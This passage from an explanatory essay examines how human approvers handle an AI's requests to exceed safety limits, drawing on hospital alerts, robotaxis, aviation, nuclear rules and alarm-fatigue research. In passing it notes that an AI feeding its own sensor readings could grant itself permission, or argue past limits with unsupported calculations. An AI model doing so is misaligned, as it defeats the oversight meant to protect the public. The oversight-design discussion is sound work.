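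The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial early because treatment was late or missing for four patients in the alert group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The board had at first objected to the study because it was so sure the alert would work that it thought withholding the alert from the control group would be unethical.

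Defenders of hard stops can point to the fourfold difference in responses and to the patients' records, which showed no injury from the delays. The drug combination that the alert discouraged can cause severe bleeding, and the trial did not establish how many bleeds the alert prevented. But four delays is a lot for the 52 patients in the alert group whose orders triggered an alert. The measure of success also favors the alert, because it counts an abandoned order as desirable even if the patient needed both drugs, as some do. A harmful delay could therefore count as a success. Strom and Schinnar considered it unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. For the break-even rule, the trial found some wrong refusals but did not measure the harm from wrong approvals.

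The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. It described an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic, but told anyone ordering warfarin to discontinue the antibiotic first. Two of the four delays involved warfarin. Nobody has shown that the wording caused them, but a refusal message in a control room should at least list whom to call for any legitimate exception. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) reports that the hospitals abandoned the alert and kept the pharmacists' calls.

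### Systems with no safe resting state

Refusal by default assumes that the system can wait safely. That assumption failed for some robotaxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city, including traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

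SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 cars stalled. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo attributes only some of the delays to the backlog, so confirmation requests do not explain every stalled car.

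The cars requested confirmation, not permission to exceed a limit, but an unanswered request still left them waiting, as it would under refusal by default. Each refusal did more harm as the number of others grew, because a single car waiting at a junction is a nuisance but hundreds can close a street. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might have required releasing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

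A heatwave could also cause many simultaneous requests on a grid, because it raises the load on every transformer. Suppose 20 substations each ask for an overload within the same 15 minutes, and properly examining each request takes three minutes. One approver can examine five, and the other 15 time out. If each timeout counts as a refusal and disconnects 15 MVA of customer load, 225 MVA is disconnected in total. A fallback that keeps hospitals supplied when one transformer is short of capacity may not do so when 15 are. Engineers therefore need to test the fallback against many simultaneous refusals before they conclude that the harm it causes is limited.

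Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts, so that the software could use some of the context itself and proceed more decisively. More staff might also have helped, but Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has per car.

Shutting down a nuclear reactor has its own risks. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Enforcement Manual, Appendix F, Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), a reactor is safest when it is either shut down or running at power, and the transition between the two can increase the risk. If a limit requires a shutdown because a backup pump needs six more hours of repair, obeying the limit could be more dangerous than waiting. In severe weather, a shutdown might also weaken an already strained grid.

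### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

An aircraft has no resting state in flight, and manufacturers disagree about whether pilots should be able to exceed its limits. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers relay the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, have hard limits. The pilot cannot load the airframe beyond 2.5 *g*, or 2.5 times its weight, even in an emergency. Boeing's 777 has soft limits, which means it warns the pilot and makes the controls heavier but lets a pilot who keeps pulling go further.

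*Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) illustrates the dispute with a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that fell about 31,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled about 5 *g* while regaining control, which tore off large parts of the tail, but the aircraft landed in San Francisco. Ron Rogers, an Airbus pilot who led a technical committee of the US pilots' union, thought pilots should be free to risk breaking the aircraft if the alternative was hitting the ground. John Lauber of Airbus replied that an Airbus would have given up altitude to keep its speed and so never entered the dive.

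Rogers's committee had already tested the two designs by having pilots fly the manoeuvre for escaping rising ground in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777 (*Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, Rogers, 1999). The 777's soft limits gave no distinct advantage. Pilots got more consistent results with the A330, and reached the target values faster, because they could pull the stick all the way back without fear of overstressing the aircraft. The committee still preferred soft limits, in case of a situation the designers had not foreseen, but acknowledged that this preference was subjective.

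Enforcing a safety limit has sometimes been more dangerous than overriding it. In 1993, an Airbus A320 landing in Warsaw skimmed over water on the runway, with too little weight on its wheels for the software to recognise that it had landed. The software blocked reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. In 2008, the flight computers of a Qantas A330 responded to false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow by pushing the nose down, injuring at least 119 people. The Australian investigators' report, *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011), found no other such case in over 28 million flight hours, and Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

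These failures are rare, and Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. The figure comes from the manufacturer, and newer aircraft are also better in other ways. It also doesn't settle the dispute, because Airbus counts the 777 among the protected aircraft.

Rogers wanted hard limits with an override button. Lauber objected that pilots would need training to use it, that no data existed on which to base the training, and that an extra half *g* could turn the beginnings of a stall into a real one. A substation can more easily separate requests to exceed the limit from a human's decision to override it, because the requests come from software. The controller can reject anything the AI requests above the hard limit of 125 MVA, while a shift supervisor keeps a separate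 control for exceeding it on their own initiative. The supervisor can then respond to an unforeseen emergency without the AI being able to argue for exceeding the limit. Lauber's objection still applies, because a supervisor who has never practised an overload of that size and has no engineering data would be guessing.

### Limits that staff work around

Limits can also be so tight that people stop respecting them. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* describes how hospital staff bypass steps in their software when they feel it constrains their work instead of supporting it. Workarounds typically arise when staff face conflicting goals and a bottleneck they have an opportunity to get round. One study in a review quoted by TechTarget suggested that clinicians had accepted a hard stop because it rarely appeared. Some nurses similarly bypass an infusion pump's drug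 library, and a grid engineer tired of refusals might enter 120 MVA as the rating of a 100 MVA transformer.

This changes the calculation only if the workaround is more dangerous than an approval. If the two are equally dangerous, the break-even probability stays the same and refusing makes less difference. But an approved overload expires after 45 minutes and the controller watches it throughout, whereas a false rating stays in force every evening. Suppose an unsafe overload is therefore five times as harmful under a workaround, and staff work around one refusal in five. Refusing an unsafe request then causes as much overload harm on average as approving it (1/5 × 5*U* = *U*), while refusing a safe one still cuts off customers most of the time. Approval is therefore better unless the request is certain to be unsafe.

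### Deciding before the emergency

Most of these problems shrink if engineers make the decision while there is still time to think. Emergency ratings are the most established way to do this. Order 881, a US rule published in the Federal Register (2022), requires transmission providers to use separately determined emergency ratings. It also requires regional grid operators to be able to accept updated ratings at least hourly. *Managing Transmission Line Ratings Order No 881 Compliance Filing* (2022), from the regional operator PJM, includes transformers among the equipment that can determine a line's rating. It defines an ambient-adjusted rating as one that applies for an hour at most and reflects an up-to-date temperature forecast. With ratings like these, the AI may not need to request approval for 115 MVA on a mild evening, but in a heatwave it may have to ask at a lower load than before.

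An allowance is reliable only if engineering analysis supports it. Rogers calculated that an A320 strong enough for 3.75 *g* at a take-off weight of 169,750 pounds should withstand 4.9 *g* at 130,000 pounds, since the lighter aircraft puts less load on its structure. But an Airbus engineering executive told him that no analysis supported the higher figure. An AI could make a similarly plausible but unsupported calculation for a transformer.

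Owners can go further and authorise an exceedance in advance, with fixed triggers. The controller might allow 115 MVA for 45 minutes if a neighbouring transformer has failed, every fan is running and the oil is below a set temperature. The exceedance can then go ahead if no one responds to the request, but only in conditions that engineers have studied. The controller must check the triggers with its own sensors, since an AI that supplied the readings could grant itself permission. The Qantas accident showed that even independent computers can act on bad data, so the controller should treat inconsistent readings as a failed trigger.

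eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, part of the US rules for newer reactor licences, allows a plant to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if public safety needs immediate action and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. A senior or otherwise suitably licensed operator must approve the departure first. The same rules let an automated system refuse a demand for more or less power when meeting it could endanger the plant. It makes sense for a substation, too, to let a machine refuse on its own but require a licensed person to authorise an emergency departure, at least outside the conditions that engineers have approved in advance.

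The NRC has a fast process for less urgent cases. A plant can ask by phone for temporary relief from an operating limit, and must follow up in writing within two working days whether or not the request was granted. It has to show that it could not reasonably have avoided the problem, and explain how it will offset the extra risk. One test is that the increase in the yearly frequency of core damage, multiplied by the length of the exception, should be no more than 5 in 10 million. If broken equipment raised that frequency by 1 in 20,000 per year, a three-day exception would pass because it adds about 4.1 in 10 million, but a four-day exception would fail because it adds about 5.5 in 10 million. Plants may also make a qualitative case.

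The NRC keeps refusal as the default even in these cases. A plant must follow the limit while NRC staff deliberate and if they don't answer in time, and no exception may go beyond a safety limit. This is tolerable because someone is available to respond. The procedure names the officials who decide and allows for deputies, but it requires about ten people, far too many for a decision in 15 minutes. A grid company would need one duty engineer with the authority to decide, a deputy, and enough extra staff on the hottest evenings to handle many requests at once.

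If the AI keeps requesting the same overload and the transformer handles it without failing, the owner should consider raising the limit. But a clean record is weak evidence of safety by itself. After *n* overloads without a failure, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 3/*n*. Getting that rate below a break-even point of 0.1% would take about 3,000 overloads without a failure, while getting it below one in six would take fewer than 20. The estimate also assumes that future evenings will resemble past ones, which is doubtful because the insulation ages. If each overload uses up six hours of insulation life, a July of nightly requests uses up nearly eight days, with no visible sign. Engineers who review the rating after repeated approvals should therefore also inspect the transformer, and may find that the existing limit is already too high.

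## Why approving almost everything can look reasonable

A long run of overloads without a failure also affects the approver, who sees nearly every approval turn out well. Suppose an approver decides 1,000 requests, 10 of which are unsafe, and refuses 80% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. That is decent accuracy for someone who has only a few minutes and incomplete information. The approver makes 107 refusals, 99 of them wrong, and 893 approvals, only two of them wrong.

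Most of the refusals are wrong because there are 99 safe requests for every unsafe one, so even a small error rate on the safe requests produces many more wrong refusals than there are unsafe requests to catch. An approver who approved everything without reading would be right 990 times out of 1,000, compared with 899 times for the one who reads the requests.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on how people perceive faint signals, separates the approver's sensitivity from their criterion, which this record mixes together. Sensitivity is how well the approver can tell unsafe requests from safe ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of danger they need before refusing.

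Imagine that the approver gives every request a danger score. Unsafe requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, since a safe overload on a hot evening can look worse than an unsafe one with a faulty temperature sensor. Sensitivity (*d′*) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and the criterion is the score above which the approver refuses. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, give the usual formulas:

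*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the catch rate, the share of unsafe requests that the approver refuses, and *F* is the share of safe requests they refuse. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. With *H* at 80% and *F* at 10%, *d′* is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and the criterion *c* is 0.22. A positive *c* means the approver leans towards approving.

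Better information, such as an independent reading of the oil temperature, raises *d′* and can reduce both kinds of error. Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The three approvers in this table all have a *d′* of 2.12. As before, *D* is the harm from refusing a safe request and *U* is the harm from approving an unsafe one.

| Who decides the 1,000 requests | Unsafe ones approved (of 10) | Safe ones refused (of 990) | Decisions that are right | Total harm if *U* = 1,000*D* | Total harm if *U* = 5*D* |
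|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: everything goes through | 10 | 0 | 99.0% | 10,000*D* | 50*D* |
| A lenient approver | 5.8 | 10 | 98.4% | 5,800*D* | 39*D* |
| The approver in the example | 2 | 99 | 89.9% | 2,100*D* | 109*D* |
| A wary approver | 0.5 | 313 | 68.6% | 810*D* | 316*D* |
| Nobody: everything fails | 0 | 990 | 1.0% | 990*D* | 990*D* |

If an unsafe overload can burn down the substation (*U* = 1,000*D*), the wary approver does the least harm despite being wrong almost a third of the time. A manager who judged approvers by how often they were right would promote the lenient one instead. But where the protection limits the damage (*U* = 5*D*), the lenient approver is the best of the five, so a high approval rate is not a fault in itself.

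### What a refusal costs the approver

An approver's experience is even more lopsided than these figures, because nobody learns whether a refused overload would have made the transformer fail. The 8 correct refusals look just like the 99 wrong ones, because in both cases customers lost power and nothing burned. An unsafe approval can also go unnoticed if it damages only the insulation inside the tank. At three requests a month, an unsafe one arrives about every 33 months, so an approver could say yes to everything for years before anything visibly went wrong.

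The approver also faces different consequences from the public. Suppose every refusal, right or wrong, brings the approver one unit of trouble, in angry phone calls and a report to write. A failed overload brings 50 units, from an inquiry and perhaps a lost job. Refusing is then better for the approver only when the probability of danger is above 1 in 50, or 2%. For the public, with *U* = 1,000*D*, the break-even probability is about 0.1%. The average request in the example has a 1% chance of being unsafe, so it is rational for the approver to allow it even though refusing would be better for the public. Heavier blame can instead make the approver refuse too often. If the inquiry brought 5,000 units of trouble, refusing would be better for the approver at any probability above 0.02%, and customers would lose power in cases where the public would rather have risked the overload.

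These units are invented, but people in a laboratory study followed their own payoffs in a similar way. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers of faulty product, and the students had to decide whether to rework each container while also doing sums to order chemicals. They earned points that were worth money. A right decision about a container earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and each correct order earned 1.5.

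In one group, only 10% of the alarms were true, and the students had no way to check them. By the second half of the experiment, they acted on about 16% of alarms. Ignoring an alarm was usually correct and left more time for the orders. Manzey and colleagues call this a rational choice, "albeit not with respect to safety". The students lost the same two points for a missed fault as for needless rework, but a real plant would be unlikely to treat the two as equally bad.

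### Warnings that are usually false

A designer might try to help the approver by having software flag dangerous requests, but the same arithmetic applies to the flags. If the software flags 80% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones, only 7.5% of the requests it flags are unsafe. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that this share, called the positive predictive value, is often low even for very sensitive detectors. Wiczorek and Meyer explain that designers usually lower it further by setting thresholds to catch the slightest deviation, because they want to miss as few real dangers as possible.

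People who experience many false alarms respond to later alarms slowly or not at all. Breznitz described this cry-wolf effect in 1984. Manzey and colleagues report that in an experiment by Getty and colleagues, people still responded quickly when 39% of warnings were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were.

Many people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are right. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, and about 10% responded to all alarms or none.

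Matching, or responding to alarms as often as they are true, feels fair but does worse than a fixed rule of always making the likelier choice when nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random 30% is right 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), while someone who ignores them all is right 70% of the time. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, report that people match even with money at stake, although many of them rate the fixed rule as better once someone describes it to them. An approver who matched would refuse about 1% of requests because about 1% are unsafe. If the approver picked those refusals without examining the requests, they would catch about one unsafe request in a hundred.

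Averages can exaggerate how common matching is. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, the mean response rates at low reliability looked like near-perfect matching, but individual students behaved differently. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly all of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

The same researchers then let a new group of students check each alarm against an image of the container, which always showed whether the alarm was correct. Checking took about eight seconds, during which the students could not place orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, the students checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time, though they placed fewer orders as a result. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little, but adding a third task brought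 back some of the cry-wolf effect, and students ignored most alarms when 90% were false.

The ability to check may also explain why air traffic controllers seem to cope well with false alerts. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that two aircraft were getting too close. Although 47% were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert came, which they could do because they were watching the traffic themselves. Results in simulators are more mixed. Student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) complied with alerts less as false ones increased, and flew better as a result. But drivers in *Can unreliable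 auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored warning sounds whether or not they were reliable.

For requests to exceed a limit, this evidence favours giving the approver few competing tasks and a quick check that doesn't depend on the AI, such as the controller's own readings. The check will be less decisive than the students' image, because readings of load and oil temperature cannot show whether the insulation contains moisture.

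The absence of a flag can also mislead an approver. Meyer distinguishes compliance, which means acting when a warning appears, from reliance, which means doing nothing when none does. An approver who approves every unflagged request is relying on the software to have caught any problems. In Manzey and colleagues' checking experiment, students checked more of the "all clear" signals when those signals were less reliable. They checked almost none when 98% were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. Under the heavier workload, they checked only about 9% when 93% were correct.

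### Rare dangers are easier to miss

People who are looking for a danger also miss it more often when it is rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images, somewhat like airport X-rays, for a target. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists replications with letters, baggage, driving hazards and mammograms.

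*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026), a meta-analysis, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent" (their criterion shifted by 1.8 standardised units). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, barely changed (0.13 units, which could be chance). If this carries over to approvers, those who rarely see unsafe requests can still recognise them about as well, but demand more evidence before refusing. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported the largest effects, which may be a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects lacked usable data.

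Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift towards answering "absent" when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. An approver gets similar feedback whenever an approved overload ends and the temperature returns to normal. In some tasks where people sort items into categories, withholding feedback has had the opposite effect, and people stretched a category to include milder cases as examples of it became rare. In search tasks, withholding feedback has generally only weakened the shift towards "absent".

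Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. According to HealthManagement.org's summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session.

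Other researchers did not find the effect, or found a way to remove it. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let half of their 20 participants press a key to correct their previous answer. When only 2% of searches contained a target, participants who could correct their answers missed 10% of targets, and the others missed 31%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

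They doubted that such slips explained errors in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image instead of under three. By the same reasoning, an approver with 15 minutes for each request should make few slips. But Evans and colleagues later found that radiologists did miss more cancers when cancer was rare, so slow work may have a similar problem. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, which would also apply to slow work. An approver who can withdraw an approval immediately could undo a slip, but that would not help with a request they had misjudged or barely read.

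Each kind of unsafe request is rarer than unsafe requests as a whole. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If 1% of overload requests are unsafe, those made unsafe by a stuck fan or by a sensor that reads low might each be one in several hundred. No approver at a quiet substation would see enough of either kind to learn to recognize it. The percentages themselves do not apply to approvers, because reading a request is a different task from searching an image.

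### What an approval rate can show

Suppose a grid company reports that it approved 97% of 1,000 requests, and that 10 of the 1,000 were unsafe. Its approver may have examined every request and refused the 10 unsafe ones, along with 20 safe ones that looked doubtful. Or the approver may have approved 970 without reading them, while the other 30 timed out during breaks and counted as refusals. If those 30 were a random selection, they included 0.3 unsafe requests on average. The approval rate is the same in both cases, but the catch rate is 100% in the first and averages 3% in the second.

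If the company knows roughly how many requests are unsafe, it can use the approval rate to work out the largest share of them that the approver could have caught. For example, if 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and the approver allowed 99.5% of the total, the approver refused only five and so missed at least half of the unsafe ones. A sudden change in the rate is also worth investigating, although it could mean either that the approver has become stricter or that the AI is making riskier requests.

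Measuring how well people judge requests requires their approval rates for both unsafe and safe ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for 80 unpaid volunteers who approved or denied the actions of a simulated office agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. With a conventional prompt, which briefly described the next action, volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the safe ones. With an interface that quoted the user's restriction and linked the action to the earlier steps behind it, they approved 24.2% and 85.8%. These rates give a *d′* of about 1.3 for the conventional prompt and 1.8 for the other interface, so the added information seems to have helped people tell unsafe requests from safe ones as well as making them more cautious.

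In normal operation, the overall approval rate would hide most of that improvement. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the fuller interface would lead to about 61 fewer approvals, only three of them for unsafe requests. The other 58 would be for safe requests, so anyone looking at the total would mainly see more obstruction. People would probably also be more inclined to approve requests than they were in the study, because unsafe ones would be so rare.

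### How often an agent should ask

Since an approver makes mistakes and takes time, designers also have to decide when asking is worthwhile. The approver in the example wrongly refuses 99 safe requests and approves 2 unsafe ones, for a total loss of 99*D* + 2*U*. The loss would be 10*U* from approving everything and 990*D* from refusing everything. Asking this approver is better than both only if *U* is between about 12 and 446 times *D*, even before counting the approver's time. Above that range, the company would do better to refuse every request, unless it can find a warier or better-informed approver. Below it, the company would do better to approve every request, because the wrong refusals do more harm than the overloads the approver prevents.

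This calculation treats every request as identical and separate from the others. But an agent's work often consists of many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, models how often an agent should stop for confirmation during such a task. The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents that finished the whole task before anyone checked the result. People who noticed an error went back through the steps to find where it happened, told the agent how to fix it and waited while the agent redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

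The model gives each step a probability of success and assumes that after one error all later steps are wrong until someone corrects it. If a person has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes at step *j*, the expected time to finish is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = time to check at *j* + P(no error by *j*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [time to find, correct and redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

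*V* is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step, and the sum covers every step *m* after *i* up to *j*. The software works backwards from the end of the task and finds the best next check from each point. It schedules more checks when errors are more likely or redoing the work takes longer, and fewer when each check takes longer.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The agent's assumed success rate per step ranged from 87.5% to 93%, giving it about a one-in-three chance of finishing a task without an error. Compared with checking only at the end, scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Nearly all of the saving came from tasks with early mistakes, where the checks cut the time by about 29%, while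 they added 4.5% when the mistakes came late.

The model measures only time, so it suits tasks where the worst outcome is having to redo the work. If the agent hardly ever makes mistakes, the model will schedule hardly any checks, however bad a mistake would be. Zhou and colleagues also suggest raising the estimated success rate as the agent does well, so that it asks less often. In a substation, the software would then treat a clean record as grounds for fewer checks, with the same risk of inferring too much from a few dozen uneventful evenings.

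They recognise that stakes matter, and propose that future models include money and risk as well as time. They also suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. A request to exceed a safety limit is a strong candidate for such a check. The scheduling method could still help with earlier steps, such as checking the demand forecast at 16:00, when there is time to correct it, instead of at 17:50.

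## Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue means that people respond less well to alarms because they receive more than they can handle. It could occur even if every alarm were true and no two were alike. At 16:00 a control room may be quiet enough for someone to check a demand forecast carefully. By 17:50, the disturbance that led the AI to request an overload may also have set off 30 alarms that the approver has to deal with too.

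People also ignore alarms that have usually been false (the cry-wolf effect), even if only a few arrive each day. And they respond less to a message as it is repeated, even if it is always true (habituation).

| Cause | When the response should get worse | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Many alarms arrive close together, true or not | Fewer alarms or more staff |
| False alarms | Few alarms turn out to be true, even at a slow pace | Better detection, or a quick way to check |
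| Repetition | The same message keeps returning, even if true | Fewer repeats or a changed presentation |

The three causes of alarm fatigue (volume, false alarms and repetition) are hard to separate in practice, because a system that sends too many alarms usually sends many false and repeated ones. Removing the false alarms also reduces the volume. If a doctor dismisses an alert within a second, nobody can tell from the computer's log which cause was responsible.

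Much of the medical literature doesn't try to separate the different aspects of alarm fatigue. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, defines alert fatigue as a "unified construct" that covers both high override rates and a shift from careful thought to mental shortcuts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors found mainly negative effects. It attributes these effects to "high volumes of false or non-actionable alerts", without separating the number of alerts from their unreliability or lack of usefulness.

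Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, object that researchers usually infer alert fatigue, a mental state, from overrides and response times. The team interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Many recognised alerts by title or colour and dismissed them at once, often without feeling fatigued. Others felt worn down by alerts they did read, because working out what to do took so much effort. An override rate would count the first group as fatigued and could miss the second.

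### How control rooms measure the load

Industrial plants have more precise measures than hospitals. The most influential guide is EEMUA 191, which the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999. It is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the new edition includes material on remote sites, which matters to grid companies because their control centres supervise many unstaffed substations. The corresponding American standard is ISA-18.2, and the international one is IEC 62682.

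The basic measure is the number of alarms per operator in ten minutes. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains that this interval is used because an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the plant respond before they are ready for the next. The document draws on both standards and the third edition of EEMUA 191.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
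|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes, with the plant stable | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Below 1% | Above 2.5% |
| Stale alarms | Fewer than 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Share of alarms with low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | A large departure from this |

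An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. An alarm is standing while its cause persists, and becomes stale after about 24 hours. Stale alarms don't add to the alarm rate, but they fill the list where the operator has to notice new ones.

A plant needs several of these measures because its average alarm rate can be acceptable even when it has alarm floods. An average of one alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, which is manageable if they are evenly spread. If all 144 arrive within an hour, the operator gets 24 every ten minutes. Even the target of 1% of time in flood allows about seven hours of flood a month, likely when the plant is in trouble.

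The figures are benchmarks for large process plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them. Many plants are far from meeting the benchmarks. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), following EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms by an order of magnitude, and companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of the state of the plant.

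### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire, and staff shut down most of the affected units during the morning. They kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. Liquid kept flowing into one of its vessels but could not get out, because the outlet valve was shut even though the control system showed it as open. The excess eventually reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and broke a pipe there. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded some five hours after the storm first disrupted the refinery, causing minor injuries to 26 people.

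The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, published its investigation of the explosion in 1997. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. If they shared the work equally, each received 125 alarms in ten minutes, more than 12 times the rate now used to define the start of an alarm flood. Alarm priorities were of little use to them because the system displayed 87% of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, although many only provided information.

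Distrust or habituation may have played a part earlier in the day, but neither is needed to explain what happened in those 11 minutes. Nobody could have examined 275 alarms in that time, even if every alarm had been genuine and unfamiliar.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the alarms as one cause among several, along with poor maintenance, a modification nobody had assessed for its consequences, and displays that gave no overview of the process. The valve would have stayed shut even with fewer alarms, but a display comparing the flow into and out of the vessel might have revealed the problem even with all 275 alarms sounding. HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. An exceedance request during a disturbance is likewise a request to keep equipment running.

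A more recent accident shows that floods can last much longer. In September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two employees. They had released liquid from an overfilled vessel to the ground, where it formed a vapour cloud that ignited. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists alarm flood as one of four safety issues. The board counted 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire, or about 52 every ten minutes. Even if four operators had shared them equally, that average rate would have been a flood for each operator. The board concluded that the alarms contributed to delays and errors in dealing with the overflow.

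### What override rates in hospitals can show

Most of the statistics on ignored alerts come from hospitals. When a doctor prescribes electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings.

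According to the review, many overrides may have been justified, although people often cite this range as proof of alert fatigue. In one of its studies, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override a valid alert. Doctors also seemed to distinguish between warnings. At one hospital, they overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts but 93% of minor interaction alerts. The review, reprinted in van der Sijs's doctoral thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), found no relationship between the number of alerts a system produced and the share that doctors overrode. If volume were the main cause of overrides, systems that produced more alerts should have had higher override rates, but the review had too few studies to rule volume out.

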